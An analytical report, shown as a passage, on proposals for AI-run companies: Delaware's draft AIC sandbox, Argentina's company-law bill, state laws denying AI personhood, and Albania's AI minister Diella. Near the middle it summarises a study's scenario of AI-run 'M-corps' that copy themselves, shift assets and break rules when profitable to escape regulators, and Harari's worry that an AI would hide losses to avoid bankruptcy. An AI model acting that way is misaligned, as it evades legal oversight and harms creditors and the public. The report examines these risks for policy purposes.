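The AI agent would manage the AIC's business and record every action it took. The member would have to keep the trial's records for two years after leaving the sandbox, and the Administrator could demand them at any time. Suppliers and journalists could not get them from the state, because the draft exempts sandbox records from Delaware's freedom of information law. An investigator who already had a reason to look could use the log, but outsiders would have little chance of discovering a reason to investigate.

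The company's operating agreement would have to summarise the agent's "structure, abilities, and training". The member could change the model without amending this summary as long as it remained correct, so a vague summary might allow many changes. If the agent stopped working altogether, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint a replacement within 30 days.

The agent could not go to court on its own. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that can sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft's text, only the member may start a lawsuit in the AIC's name to enforce its rights. If a supplier kept the AIC's money and sent no parts, Dana's company would have to decide whether to sue.

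### Suspension and the end of the programme

The Administrator could suspend a trial or end it immediately, and could order the AIC to dissolve. It could do so if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the member had broken the law or was about to, or if there was activity outside the approved purpose or harm to Delaware's residents. The member could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. A creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC.

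In theory, these powers make revocation fast. But dissolving a company does not switch off its software, so an applicant must also swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent. The draft does not require a demonstration, which would be much better evidence than a sworn statement, but the committee could presumably ask for one.

The sandbox could start up to six months after enactment and would stay open for 30 months. The whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment. A full 24-month trial would therefore have to begin in the sandbox's first six months. At the end, Dana's company would have up to 60 days to wind the trial down if it had given notice in time. It would still have to honour lasting obligations such as warranties.

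The draft does not cover AICs that still exist when the Act expires. Some of its provisions make sense only in a permanent law, such as the rule that the state cancels an AIC after three years of unpaid tax. Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC from the sandbox into ordinary Delaware law if the trials go well.

### Where a person still has to act

An AIC may have only one member, and that member cannot be another AIC. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt, the AIC dissolves unless somebody has already taken over the membership, and the operating agreement cannot change this. These rules prevent an AIC from having no member and two AICs from owning each other, but they do not ensure that the member pays attention to the company.

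The member must sign the AIC's filings under penalty of perjury, but an "agent" may sign for the member if the filing confirms the agent's authority. The drafters probably meant a lawyer or employee, but they did not expressly limit the term to humans, which is careless in a law about AI agents.

An AIC must also have a member representative, an individual who acts for the member and whose contact details the registered agent keeps up to date. By accepting the job, this person agrees that Delaware's courts have jurisdiction over them in disputes about the AIC. The draft does not require the representative to supervise the AI agent, and the public certificate does not include their name.

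Under the draft law, the registered agent must already serve more than 50 ordinary companies and keep a Delaware office open during business hours, with a human officer generally present. It must also follow the state's rules on verifying the identities of its contacts. The Court of Chancery could bar a registered agent that broke the rules or deceived the public. A court would therefore always have an office to contact, though the person there might know nothing about how the AIC was run.

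Finally, an AIC may not be a bank, so it cannot run the bank identity checks that wholesalers and cloud providers rely on. The draft takes its definition of banking from Delaware's corporation law, where it mainly means taking deposits or issuing notes that circulate as money. An AIC could apparently still lend money or trade shares.

### When the member is itself a company

The draft defines a member as either an individual or a Delaware business, but the sandbox accepts only organisations, so no AIC would have a human member during the trial period. The restriction may be meant to attract established, well-funded businesses, which would be sensible, but it weakens the link between an AIC and a human.

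A human member who used the AIC for fraud could lose their own house. If the bicycle company is the member, a successful claimant can take what the company owns, but Dana and the other four friends are protected by its limited liability. The friends could also sell the bicycle company to a stranger. A direct transfer of the AIC has to appear on its public certificate, but this sale would not, because the bicycle company would still be the member. American companies no longer have to report a change of owners to the Treasury.

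The ban on AICs as members also doesn't cover ordinary LLCs, and Bayern argues that an ordinary LLC's operating agreement can already commit it to follow a program. If that is right, software could be making the decisions for both an AIC and the LLC that is its member. The committee could refuse an applicant that seemed to have nobody in charge, and it would have a good opportunity to notice, because the application requires a human contact and information about key personnel. A permanent law without a committee would have no equivalent check.

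The AIC's bank might then know more about the AIC than the state does. It would identify any large owners behind the bicycle company under the ownership test, and it would have to name one individual under the control test. The obvious candidate is the member representative. But the bank would be recording the representative as the AIC's manager, even though the representative's only formal job is to act for the owner and the AIC's own certificate would state that an AI agent manages the business.

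### What the agent knows and intends

Many legal claims depend on what a defendant knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended whatever it did or told someone else to do, along with the consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen.

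Suppose the parts business sells a brake that its maker had recalled two years earlier, and the buyer, a repair shop, sues for misrepresentation. With a human seller, the shop might have to find an email showing that somebody had read the recall notice. Under the draft law, the shop would only need to show that the notice was in the model's training data, or perhaps just that the agent could have worked out that the brake was dangerous.

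That standard is much stricter than the one people face, since the law does not presume that most people know everything they have read. For a model trained on a large part of the internet, "can derive" might cover almost any published fact. Courts would probably narrow it, and the draft does not explain how an AIC could rebut the presumption. Even so, the presumption seems better than asking a jury to decide what a language model had in mind. It would help less in a criminal case, where prosecutors ordinarily have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

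The presumption of knowledge covers the agent and the AIC but not the member. A claimant seeking money from the bicycle company would still have to show what it knew or should have known.

### The capital test

The member's strongest protection applies only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harmful act took place. To meet that definition, the AIC must be able to continue in business, have enough capital for the kind of business it does, and pay its debts as they fall due. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount, and its cash and near-cash must at least equal that minimum. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft contains no figure.

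Suppose the minimum is $250,000. The parts business has assets of $900,000, mostly stock, and owes $600,000. It has $200,000 in cash.

| | Now | After the member adds $50,000 in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $900,000 | $950,000 |
| Liabilities plus minimum capital | $850,000 | $850,000 |
| Asset test | Passes | Passes |
| Cash | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Minimum capital | $250,000 | $250,000 |
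| Cash test | Fails | Passes |

The AIC is worth $300,000 after its debts but still fails the test, because it could not sell its warehouse full of bicycle chains quickly enough to pay a claim. The member would have to make up the difference. The AIC also could not pay its member profits if the payment would leave it failing the test.

An AIC that passes can later fail. Its liabilities include contingent ones, such as a lawsuit it may lose. If a customer brought a claim that accountants valued at $120,000, liabilities plus minimum capital would rise to $970,000, and the AIC would fail the asset test even with the extra cash. An agent that places orders all day could also push the cash balance below the minimum on Tuesday and back above it by Friday. Someone harmed on Wednesday would need the accounts for that day, and the draft does not specify who has to prove what those accounts showed.

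### How much the liability shield covers

The owners of an ordinary LLC do not normally owe its debts either, but claimants can sometimes hold them liable by showing that the company was merely the owners' instrument or acted as their agent. The draft rules out both arguments if the AIC was adequately capitalised. The member would still be liable for using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or for letting the AIC do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

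If the AIC failed the capital test, the claimant could use the two arguments again, but the member would have to pay only if one of them succeeded.

Suppose the AIC has topped up its cash and then causes $5 million of harm. It has $950,000 to share among claims of $5.6 million. If its assets sell for their full value and no creditor has priority, the victim gets about 17 cents on the dollar, or roughly $850,000, and bears the other $4 million or so.

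This might change completely under another clause, which provides that the member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and which creditors can enforce. After a $5 million judgment, the AIC would need assets of more than $5.85 million to pass the test. Read literally, the clause would make the bicycle company supply the missing $4.9 million, so limited liability would protect it from very little. A court might well reject that reading, since limited liability is the main reason to form an AIC. Even so, the clause gives some support to the law professor Ann Lipton. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that she doubts the AIC would provide the protection its drafters intend.

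Most critics worry instead that the law would protect owners too much. Jenkins asks why anyone would design a legal entity "to protect the owners of Skynet from liability". Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the liability shield excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, law professor Christopher Bruner finds "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm that such companies might cause. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

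Much of this argument can't be settled until the drafters clarify the contribution clause and the Secretary of State sets the minimum. If the clause means only that the member must restore the minimum, the size of that minimum largely determines how much of the loss from any disaster falls on the victims. A flat $250,000 might be plenty for a company that trades bicycle parts but far too little for one that runs chemical plants. The requirement of "sufficient capital" for the particular business is supposed to account for such differences, but it is vague, and courts would mostly apply it after something had gone wrong.

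### The case for registering AI-run companies

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business whether or not a state provides a legal form for them. They think a ban would fail and drive the activity offshore, onto "anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court". If the state instead registers the companies that agents run, people who deal with those companies know whom to sue, and officials can see what the companies do and close them. Callahan makes a similar argument, saying that Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its trading platforms and that it is unclear who is accountable when agents' transactions go wrong.

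The draft supports part of this. An AIC would have a known member, money set aside, a log and an address where it can be served with a lawsuit, while software with only a crypto wallet has none of these. But people who want anonymity are unlikely to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General, so the businesses that do apply will mostly be ones that courts could reach anyway. Andon Labs is already answerable for Luna's orders, and it could also get limited liability by running the shop through an ordinary LLC. This is presumably why David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the idea "seems like a solution in search of a problem".

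A trial could still be worthwhile for the evidence. Nobody knows how often an agent managing a company would break contracts or run out of money, and two years of complete logs from even a few AICs would be better than speculation. The committee must publish a final report, but it has up to six months after the last trial to do so. If the programme started late, the report might not be due until after the Act had expired, and legislators would have to decide whether to renew the Act before then.

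The people making the case also have interests in it. Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which turns laws and regulations into instructions for AI systems. Norm Ai also leads the partnership developing the framework for businesses to take part, so it could help shape the rules for AICs and later sell them compliance software. The state would not tell WHYY whether it pays Norm Ai or what written agreements they have. The refusal doesn't show anything improper, but without seeing the agreements, outsiders cannot tell how much influence Norm Ai has had.

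Patibanda-Sanchez's roles as Secretary of State could conflict. She promotes the AIC and collects the fees, and she would also set its minimum capital, review applications, chair the committee and hear appeals. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and she told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". At $1,000 a year each, 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million, or about 0.5% of the income from company taxes and fees. The sandbox itself would earn Delaware almost nothing, so any financial temptation would be to make the AIC permanent and easy to form. LoPucki predicted that states would compete in this way.

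### Splitting a business among many companies

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank has studied who pays when AI companies cause harm. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), creating such a company costs almost nothing, so an owner can split one business into many companies that each have little money. Capital rules that apply to each company separately then become ineffective.

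If a business with $2.5 million of capital causes $2 million of harm, it can pay in full as a single company. If the owner has divided it into ten companies with $250,000 each, and one of them causes the harm, the victim gets an eighth of the loss. Every company meets a $250,000 minimum in both cases.

In the sandbox, each new business idea needs its own application, so the committee would see when the same owner applied again. A permanent law that let people create AICs through a web form would lack this safeguard. The draft does not limit how many AICs one member can own, nor does it combine their liabilities. Zucca would combine liability across all companies under common control.

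Zucca's other concern is that many AI companies may use the same model. Ten AICs running one model could all make the same mistake on the same day, which is unlikely with ten bicycle shops, and the harm might exceed what all of them could pay. Capital rules may do little to prevent this. Insurance regulation, for example, requires enough capital for 99.5 per cent of cases, which can leave a firm with almost no incentive to prevent the rare shared failure in the remaining half per cent. Zucca would make model developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it, whereas Delaware's draft places no duties on developers.

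### Companies that copy themselves

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute go further in a study of what they call machine corporations, or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and trade in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one, the group challenges the regulators in court, moves assets to sister companies and creates more companies to hold them. No one can go to prison, so an M-corp would break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine.

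*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), by contrast, treats the problem of switching off AI-run corporations as already solved, because governments create corporations and can dissolve them. Arbel and colleagues are similarly optimistic that fines would work on their A-corps.

Dissolution is a real threat to a company that needs its lease, licence and reputation, but it matters much less to one of a thousand near-identical companies whose software and money are already elsewhere. Delaware's sandbox would limit such duplication because each AIC would need human approval, separate capital and a member that is not an AIC. However, the sandbox could not restrict companies formed in the Marshall Islands, and its rules do not limit how many copies of the agent a single AIC may run.

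Hoel and Aguirre propose that every company have a known person who really controls it and answers for its conduct. They would also give AI agents registration numbers linked to human supervisors, and ban AI reasoning that people cannot read. They admit that they have not worked out how far one country can restrict companies formed in another, or how to solve the old problem of people taking money to pose as the responsible human. Still, their rule would rightly require both control and responsibility, while Delaware's draft requires neither of a member representative.

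### Where the bill stands

WHYY reported in September that lawmakers were expected to consider the draft when they return in January 2027. The Sandbox Subcommittee belongs to the state's AI Commission, not the legislature, although Markovic writes that the draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the elected members of each chamber, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators.

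On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Comer complained of a "lack of transparency". He warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

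## Argentina's bill for AI-run companies, and laws that refuse AI legal status

President Javier Milei of Argentina wants ordinary company law to cover AI-run companies, whereas Delaware would begin with a supervised trial. In the Financial Times on 4 June 2026, Milei described a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would operate. It could have human shareholders but would not need any. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he added that the company would have to disclose its ultimate beneficial owners.

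The bill his government had sent to Congress a few days earlier is less radical. Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), dated 28 May, would replace a companies law in force since 1972. It includes two kinds of company that resemble what Milei described, but both still involve people.

### The Automated Company and the DAO

A company of any type could call itself an Automated Company if it did business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needed no human staff for its ordinary operation. It would have to declare this in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. Andon Market would not qualify, because it employs shop assistants.

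An Automated Company would have no employees, but it would still need an administrator. The bill's general rules require every company to have one or more administrators, which can be people or other companies. A company that takes the job must appoint one human to carry it out. Administrators cannot delegate the post, and hiring an outside manager does not reduce their duties. If Dana's bicycle company were Argentine and handed all its work to an agent, Dana could be its administrator and would still have to act with loyalty and care.

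The general rules also define a company as formed by "one or more persons", and its articles must list the members and their tax details. Members can be companies, so Milei is right that the shareholders need not be human, but this is also true of ordinary companies in most countries.

The bill's other new form, for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), is the closest it comes to allowing a company without a human in charge. Wyoming and a few other American states already let people register DAOs. An Argentine DAO could run wholly or partly by itself under a protocol, a set of technical and governance rules that determines what it does. The general rules on administrators would apply only where they are compatible with the DAO's form, so it might not need an administrator.

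The bill's text gives little support for the claim in The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders. Only members whose identity has already been verified could acquire shares in a DAO, and an AI agent has no legal identity to verify. The protocol would also have to keep every holding linked to its holder, and the registry could cancel a DAO that failed to do so. The bill's articles on DAOs set no minimum number of members and do not require the founder to be a member, but a court would probably apply the general rule that a company needs at least one person.

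### The humans a DAO would need

The Next Web, drawing on legal analyses of the draft, lists three humans whom even a DAO would need. The bill only partly supports this list.

| Post | According to the legal analyses | In the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal representative | A human who binds the company when an act needs a person's signature | The same, and the public registry records who it is |
| Promoter, who founds the company | A human with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation | A "persona", which could be a company; the liability ends once the DAO is registered |
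| Compliance officer, where money-laundering rules apply | A human | One of the legal representatives, so nobody extra |

One human could therefore be enough, since the DAO articles do not stop the promoter from also being the representative.

The promoter's unlimited liability covers only the obligations of setting up and registering the company. If the promoter owes a programmer for writing the protocol, the promoter is liable for that debt until the DAO is registered, when the DAO takes it over. The promoter's liability would normally have ended by the time the company makes decisions that nobody fully understands, though The Next Web reports a worry that it may be inadequate at that point.

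The representative remains but faces little legal risk. Representatives are liable for intentional harm, for abusing their powers, and for breaching the law, the articles or their instructions. One who honestly carried out the protocol's decisions would seldom be liable. The bill's DAO provisions also do not require the representative to understand the protocol, hold its secret keys or be able to stop it.

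The bill is tougher on people who lend their names. It forbids anyone to act as a hidden member or as a *presta nombre* (literally a "name-lender") and makes both liable without limit for any debts the company cannot pay. Few American rules are as direct. But the ban applies to members, and the most likely figurehead in a company run by software is the representative who signs its papers.

Registries would be poorly placed to notice. The bill forbids them from adding their own conditions, and the officials who supervise DAOs would need a court order to examine any parts of a protocol that are trade secrets. A DAO would have to register a replacement protocol within 30 days, so the public file should at least show which program was supposed to be in control.

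### The government's retreat

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate on 24 June. He saw no reason to think AI-run companies would be less safe, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. Many senators and invited experts were not convinced.

On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) calls the change radical, but Bullrich first spoke of humans being responsible, then proposed that the administrative body include at least one legal person, which could be a company, competent to control automated systems.

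The second version would change less for an Automated Company than the headlines suggested, because the bill already required an administrator with a human behind it. The competence requirement would be new, and it would be useful if someone tested the administrator's competence. The second version would change more for a DAO, which might otherwise have had no administrator.

The bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee on 20 August, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), and iProfesional expected no full Senate vote before the second week of September. It does not appear to have become law since. If it passed, it would take effect 180 days after publication. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, includes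 the phrase "human responsibility".

### Harari's warning and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June, warning that legal status would give non-human agents broad access to financial, economic and political systems. LoPucki had given a similar warning about companies run by algorithms. Harari feared that a country that granted AI legal status could become an "AI-state" governed by its non-human corporations.

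Harari also objected that no human would remain clearly accountable. Milei had compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602, which he credits with making limited liability available to investors. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

Milei replied on 18 June in an official statement, the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). If AI-run firms are riskier than others, he argued, there is more reason to make them legal persons, because victims can then identify the assets attached to the activity. The law could dissolve such a company, seize its assets or hold it liable, he said, just as it could if human managers had done wrong. He added that the Dutch East India Company had an army and could make treaties because the state had given it those powers.

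He is right about that history, but it is a weaker reply to Harari's fear about politics than to the comparison. Ordinary companies influence governments without armies, by lobbying them and by becoming large employers or taxpayers.

Milei also thought Harari had contradicted himself by arguing both that an AI would be reckless because nobody could imprison it, and that it would do everything in its power to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would be like death. Milei concluded that an AI with so much to lose would stay strictly within the law. But Harari's two claims are compatible, because a manager desperate to avoid bankruptcy might hide losses or move money out of reach. Whether that is safer for the company than obeying the law depends on how likely it is to be caught. It is also unclear whether a model would try to protect the company if it could carry on in another one.

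### When the money and the software are abroad

Milei wrote that he would much rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection. That is his best argument, but it depends on the company having assets that a court can reach. The bill's DAO articles set no minimum capital, whereas Delaware's draft requires one for the liability shield. Milei does not discuss assets or software held outside Argentina in his reply.

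Suppose an Automated Company in Buenos Aires sells flights and fails to book them, and an Argentine court orders it to repay customers $1 million. The company has $100,000 in an Argentine bank, $400,000 in a New York bank and $500,000 in stablecoins in a self-held wallet. Its software runs on a rented server in Ireland.

The court can quickly freeze the Argentine account. To reach the New York account, the customers would need a New York court to recognise the judgment. New York courts generally recognise foreign money judgments if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction, but the process can take months, and an agent can move the balance in seconds. The state's recognition statute excludes judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties, so Argentina could not use it to collect any fine it had imposed on the company.

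The money in the wallet is even harder to recover, because the administrator may not have the key and the stablecoin's issuer may not act on an Argentine order. So the customers can count on $100,000, have a reasonable chance of getting another $400,000, and might never get the rest.

An Argentine judge also has no direct power over the Irish hosting firm, though the firm might switch off the program if asked or if its invoices went unpaid.

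Registration would still help customers. They would have a judgment against a named company, and a liquidator appointed in Argentina could claim the company's foreign bank accounts. American courts have recognised Argentine insolvency cases. The bill would also let a court hold members or controllers liable if they used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, without proof that they intended fraud. Customers of software with only a wallet would have none of these protections, so Milei's proposal is better for them in this respect.

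The more usual comparison is with a travel agency run by a human, whom a judge can order to bring the money home and punish for refusing. The difference is one of degree, because many human owners hide money abroad anyway. It would shrink if the bill required someone in Argentina to hold the keys and be able to shut the software down. Bullrich's proposal for a competent controller could be drafted to include both requirements.

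### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have legislated in the opposite direction.

| State | Measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | House Bill 720 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 | The general legal definition of "person" excludes AI | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | House Bill 249 | Government bodies may neither grant legal personhood to AI nor recognise it | Enacted in 2024 |
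| Ohio | House Bill 469 | AI systems would be "nonsentient entities", unable to be legal persons, own property or manage companies | Introduced in September 2025; lapses at the end of 2026 unless passed |

The three enacted laws are short, and AI is only one of the things they exclude. Idaho and North Dakota also exclude animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah adds bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Legislators were evidently thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rivers and lakes legal rights as about AI.

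These laws prevent a court or agency from treating a model as an owner, a party to a contract or a defendant. American courts were not doing so anyway, so the immediate effect is small, and the laws matter more for future cases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 left room for judges to take a different view of software once it could act autonomously, but a judge in Idaho or Utah now has much less room to treat software as a person.

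None of the three prevents a company from following a program's decisions. North Dakota's definition of a person still includes organisations, so a company remains a person when its managers defer to software. The same would be true of Delaware's AIC. A Utah court could recognise the company as a legal person without recognising the AI that runs it.

Under Argentina's bill, the legal person would be the company, and the AI agent would remain its equipment. Critics sometimes miss this distinction. In ECIJA's *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), the lawyer Mauricio París calls it "a surrender of the law to technology" to give full legal personality to entities without consciousness, morality or the capacity to suffer. Companies have never had any of these. The bill is consistent with the view of Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business and wrote, according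 to The Next Web, that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop.

Ohio's bill would apply more directly to AI-run companies, because it would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers. It would also generally make the owner or user responsible for harm that a system causes. Ohio could enforce the ban against companies formed in Ohio, but companies formed elsewhere normally follow their home state's law on internal management. An Ohio company could also still appoint a human manager who did whatever the software recommended.

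In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether to give the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons". Many AI researchers and lawyers objected, and by 2020 the Parliament opposed giving AI systems legal personality.

### Licences that only humans can hold

A professional licence permits work that the state otherwise forbids, such as practising medicine or nursing. Applicants must complete the training, pass the exams and usually clear a criminal background check, and a licensing board can later suspend or revoke the licence. An AI system would need a licence to treat patients lawfully, and having money or a company would not remove that requirement.

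A Delaware law that took effect on 23 April 2026 explicitly bars nonhuman entities, including AI-powered agents, from holding a licence as a physician, physician assistant, professional nurse, practical nurse or advanced practice nurse, or using those titles, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies followed less than six weeks later. The two are reasonably consistent because they address different needs, an AIC's ability to pay its debts and a nurse's competence to care for patients.

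The ban on licences probably changed little, because no model could have met the requirement to graduate from nursing school. The ban on titles affects existing products. A company that advertises its chatbot as an "AI nurse" takes advantage of the trust patients place in licensed nurses. Oregon passed a similar ban on nursing titles in 2025, and since January 2026 California has prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed human is providing the care.

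These laws don't specify how much of the work the licensed human must do. A doctor can ask an AI system for a diagnosis, agree with it and sign. The licence requirement serves its purpose if the doctor has examined the patient and thought about the diagnosis, but the record looks the same if the doctor signs two hundred diagnoses in a morning with little or no review.

Something close to this happened before AI agents were in use. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a program flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software that sped up payments, and that it did not stop anyone from getting care because the reviews took place after treatment.

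Lawyers have been caught more easily. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers had been unable to find the cases. Opponents in a lawsuit have a strong reason to check each other's work, whereas Cigna expected only about 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

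A licensed professional has more to lose than most people who lend their names. A doctor risks a career that took a decade to build, which is more than Dana's position at a bicycle company. That should make doctors more careful, but licensing boards mostly act on complaints, and a patient who received a reasonable prescription will not complain that nobody read it. Boards would catch more if they looked at how many decisions each licence-holder approved and how long each one took, both of which approval software can record.

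Legislatures can also let software do work that normally requires a licence without giving it one. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one. Utah's law against AI personhood does not prevent this, because the system needs only the state's permission, which the state can withdraw, and pharmacies willing to fill the prescriptions.

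## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, proposed giving software a much broader role than Utah's pilot does. On 11 September 2025 he named an AI system called Diella as the minister who would oversee all public procurement, according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). Public procurement, meaning government purchasing, has a long history of corruption in Albania, and Rama promised that tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

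Before it became a minister, Diella was an assistant that helped people find documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. It first appeared there in January 2025, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* (2025). The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (2026). Its public face is an avatar of a woman in traditional Albanian dress.

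### What the decree conferred

President Bajram Begaj's decree gave Diella no powers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members. Article 2 instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Reports date the decree from 12 to 19 September, but AI World and Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quote it in almost the same words. When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

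Rama could hardly have gone further under the constitution. DW reads Article 100 as requiring every minister to be a natural person. Article 103 more directly limits the post to people who could stand for parliament, meaning adult Albanian citizens. Ministers also swear an oath before the president, and a government decision needs the signatures of the prime minister and the minister who proposed it. Albania therefore did not need a law like Utah's to keep software out of the cabinet. In a video that Rama had played to parliament on 18 September, the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," which is wrong if it refers to holding office.

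The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, but the Constitutional Court does not appear to have ruled on it. A court might find little to strike down, because the decree gives responsibility to Rama, who is eligible to hold it.

Rama is thus the responsible person and is unusually easy to identify. But a prime minister has little direct involvement in scoring individual bids, and DW found that the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports that some people elsewhere in the Balkans worry politicians will blame such avatars for unpopular decisions. The decree makes it legally harder for Rama to shift responsibility in this way.

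### What Diella has decided

Diella does not appear to have decided any tender. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot". Later that month Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant AI assistants for his party's members of parliament.

The plans for procurement have moved slowly. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target to bring AI into the process by the following autumn, apparently that of 2027 (Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*). On 17 November 2026, fourteen months after the appointment, Rama said in a speech that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system (text in Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*).

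Under the plan, companies would no longer have to gather certificates before bidding, because Diella would assemble their files from more than 40 public registers. Diella would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of budget ceilings, and the examination and scoring of bids. Rama said humans would still make the decisions. He announced a second assistant, Gjoni, and promised that losing bidders could check the whole process by hand, according to Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin*. This proposal is much more modest than an incorruptible minister, and probably better, though nobody can yet test whether the checking by hand will work.

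### A tender for school buses

When Luna ordered too many candles, Andon Labs bore the loss, but a government spends the public's money, so the law requires it to buy through a fixed procedure that losing bidders can challenge. Suppose an Albanian municipality wants 20 school buses. The table shows what software could do at each step of the purchase, whether or not Rama's plan includes it.

| Step | Software can advise by | Software in effect decides if | What remains for a human or court |
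|---|---|---|---|
| Specification: describe the buses and set a budget ceiling | Drafting requirements and comparing past prices | Officials publish its draft without asking who could meet it | An official approves the tender documents |
| Eligibility: confirm that bidders have paid their taxes and have the required experience | Searching registers and flagging gaps | It excludes a bidder and nobody looks at the reason | The evaluation committee confirms exclusions |
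| Scoring: rank the bids | Summarising bids and suggesting scores | The committee adopts its scores | Committee members sign the evaluation |
| Award: choose the winner and sign the contract | Checking the arithmetic and the paperwork | The signatory sees only the final ranking | The head of the authority signs |
| Appeal: hear a losing bidder's complaint | Finding relevant documents and rulings | The reviewers rely on the same software's scores | The Public Procurement Commission, then a court |
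| Payment: confirm delivery and pay | Matching invoices to the contract | A match releases the money automatically | Officials accept the buses and authorise payment |

Even if software only advises on scores, a small change in its advice can decide who wins a contract. Suppose a bid can earn up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The cheapest bid gets all 60, and more expensive bids get proportionally fewer. Company A bids €2 million and earns 30 points for quality, for a total of 90. Company B bids €2.2 million and earns 54.5 points for price and 36 for quality, so it wins with 90.5. If the software had given B's maintenance plan one point less, A would have won by half a point.

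When software scores the maintenance plans of two bus companies bidding for a contract, the mayor who signs the award still has full legal power to refuse. But she has no reason to refuse unless someone has read both plans and disagrees with the score. If the committee has only checked the arithmetic, the software has chosen the bus company.

The specification can matter even more. If it demands a door width that only one manufacturer offers, it rules out every other company before anybody scores a bid. Software that scored the bids correctly would then award the contract to the favoured company, and nothing in its log would look wrong.

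### The investigation of the agency that built Diella

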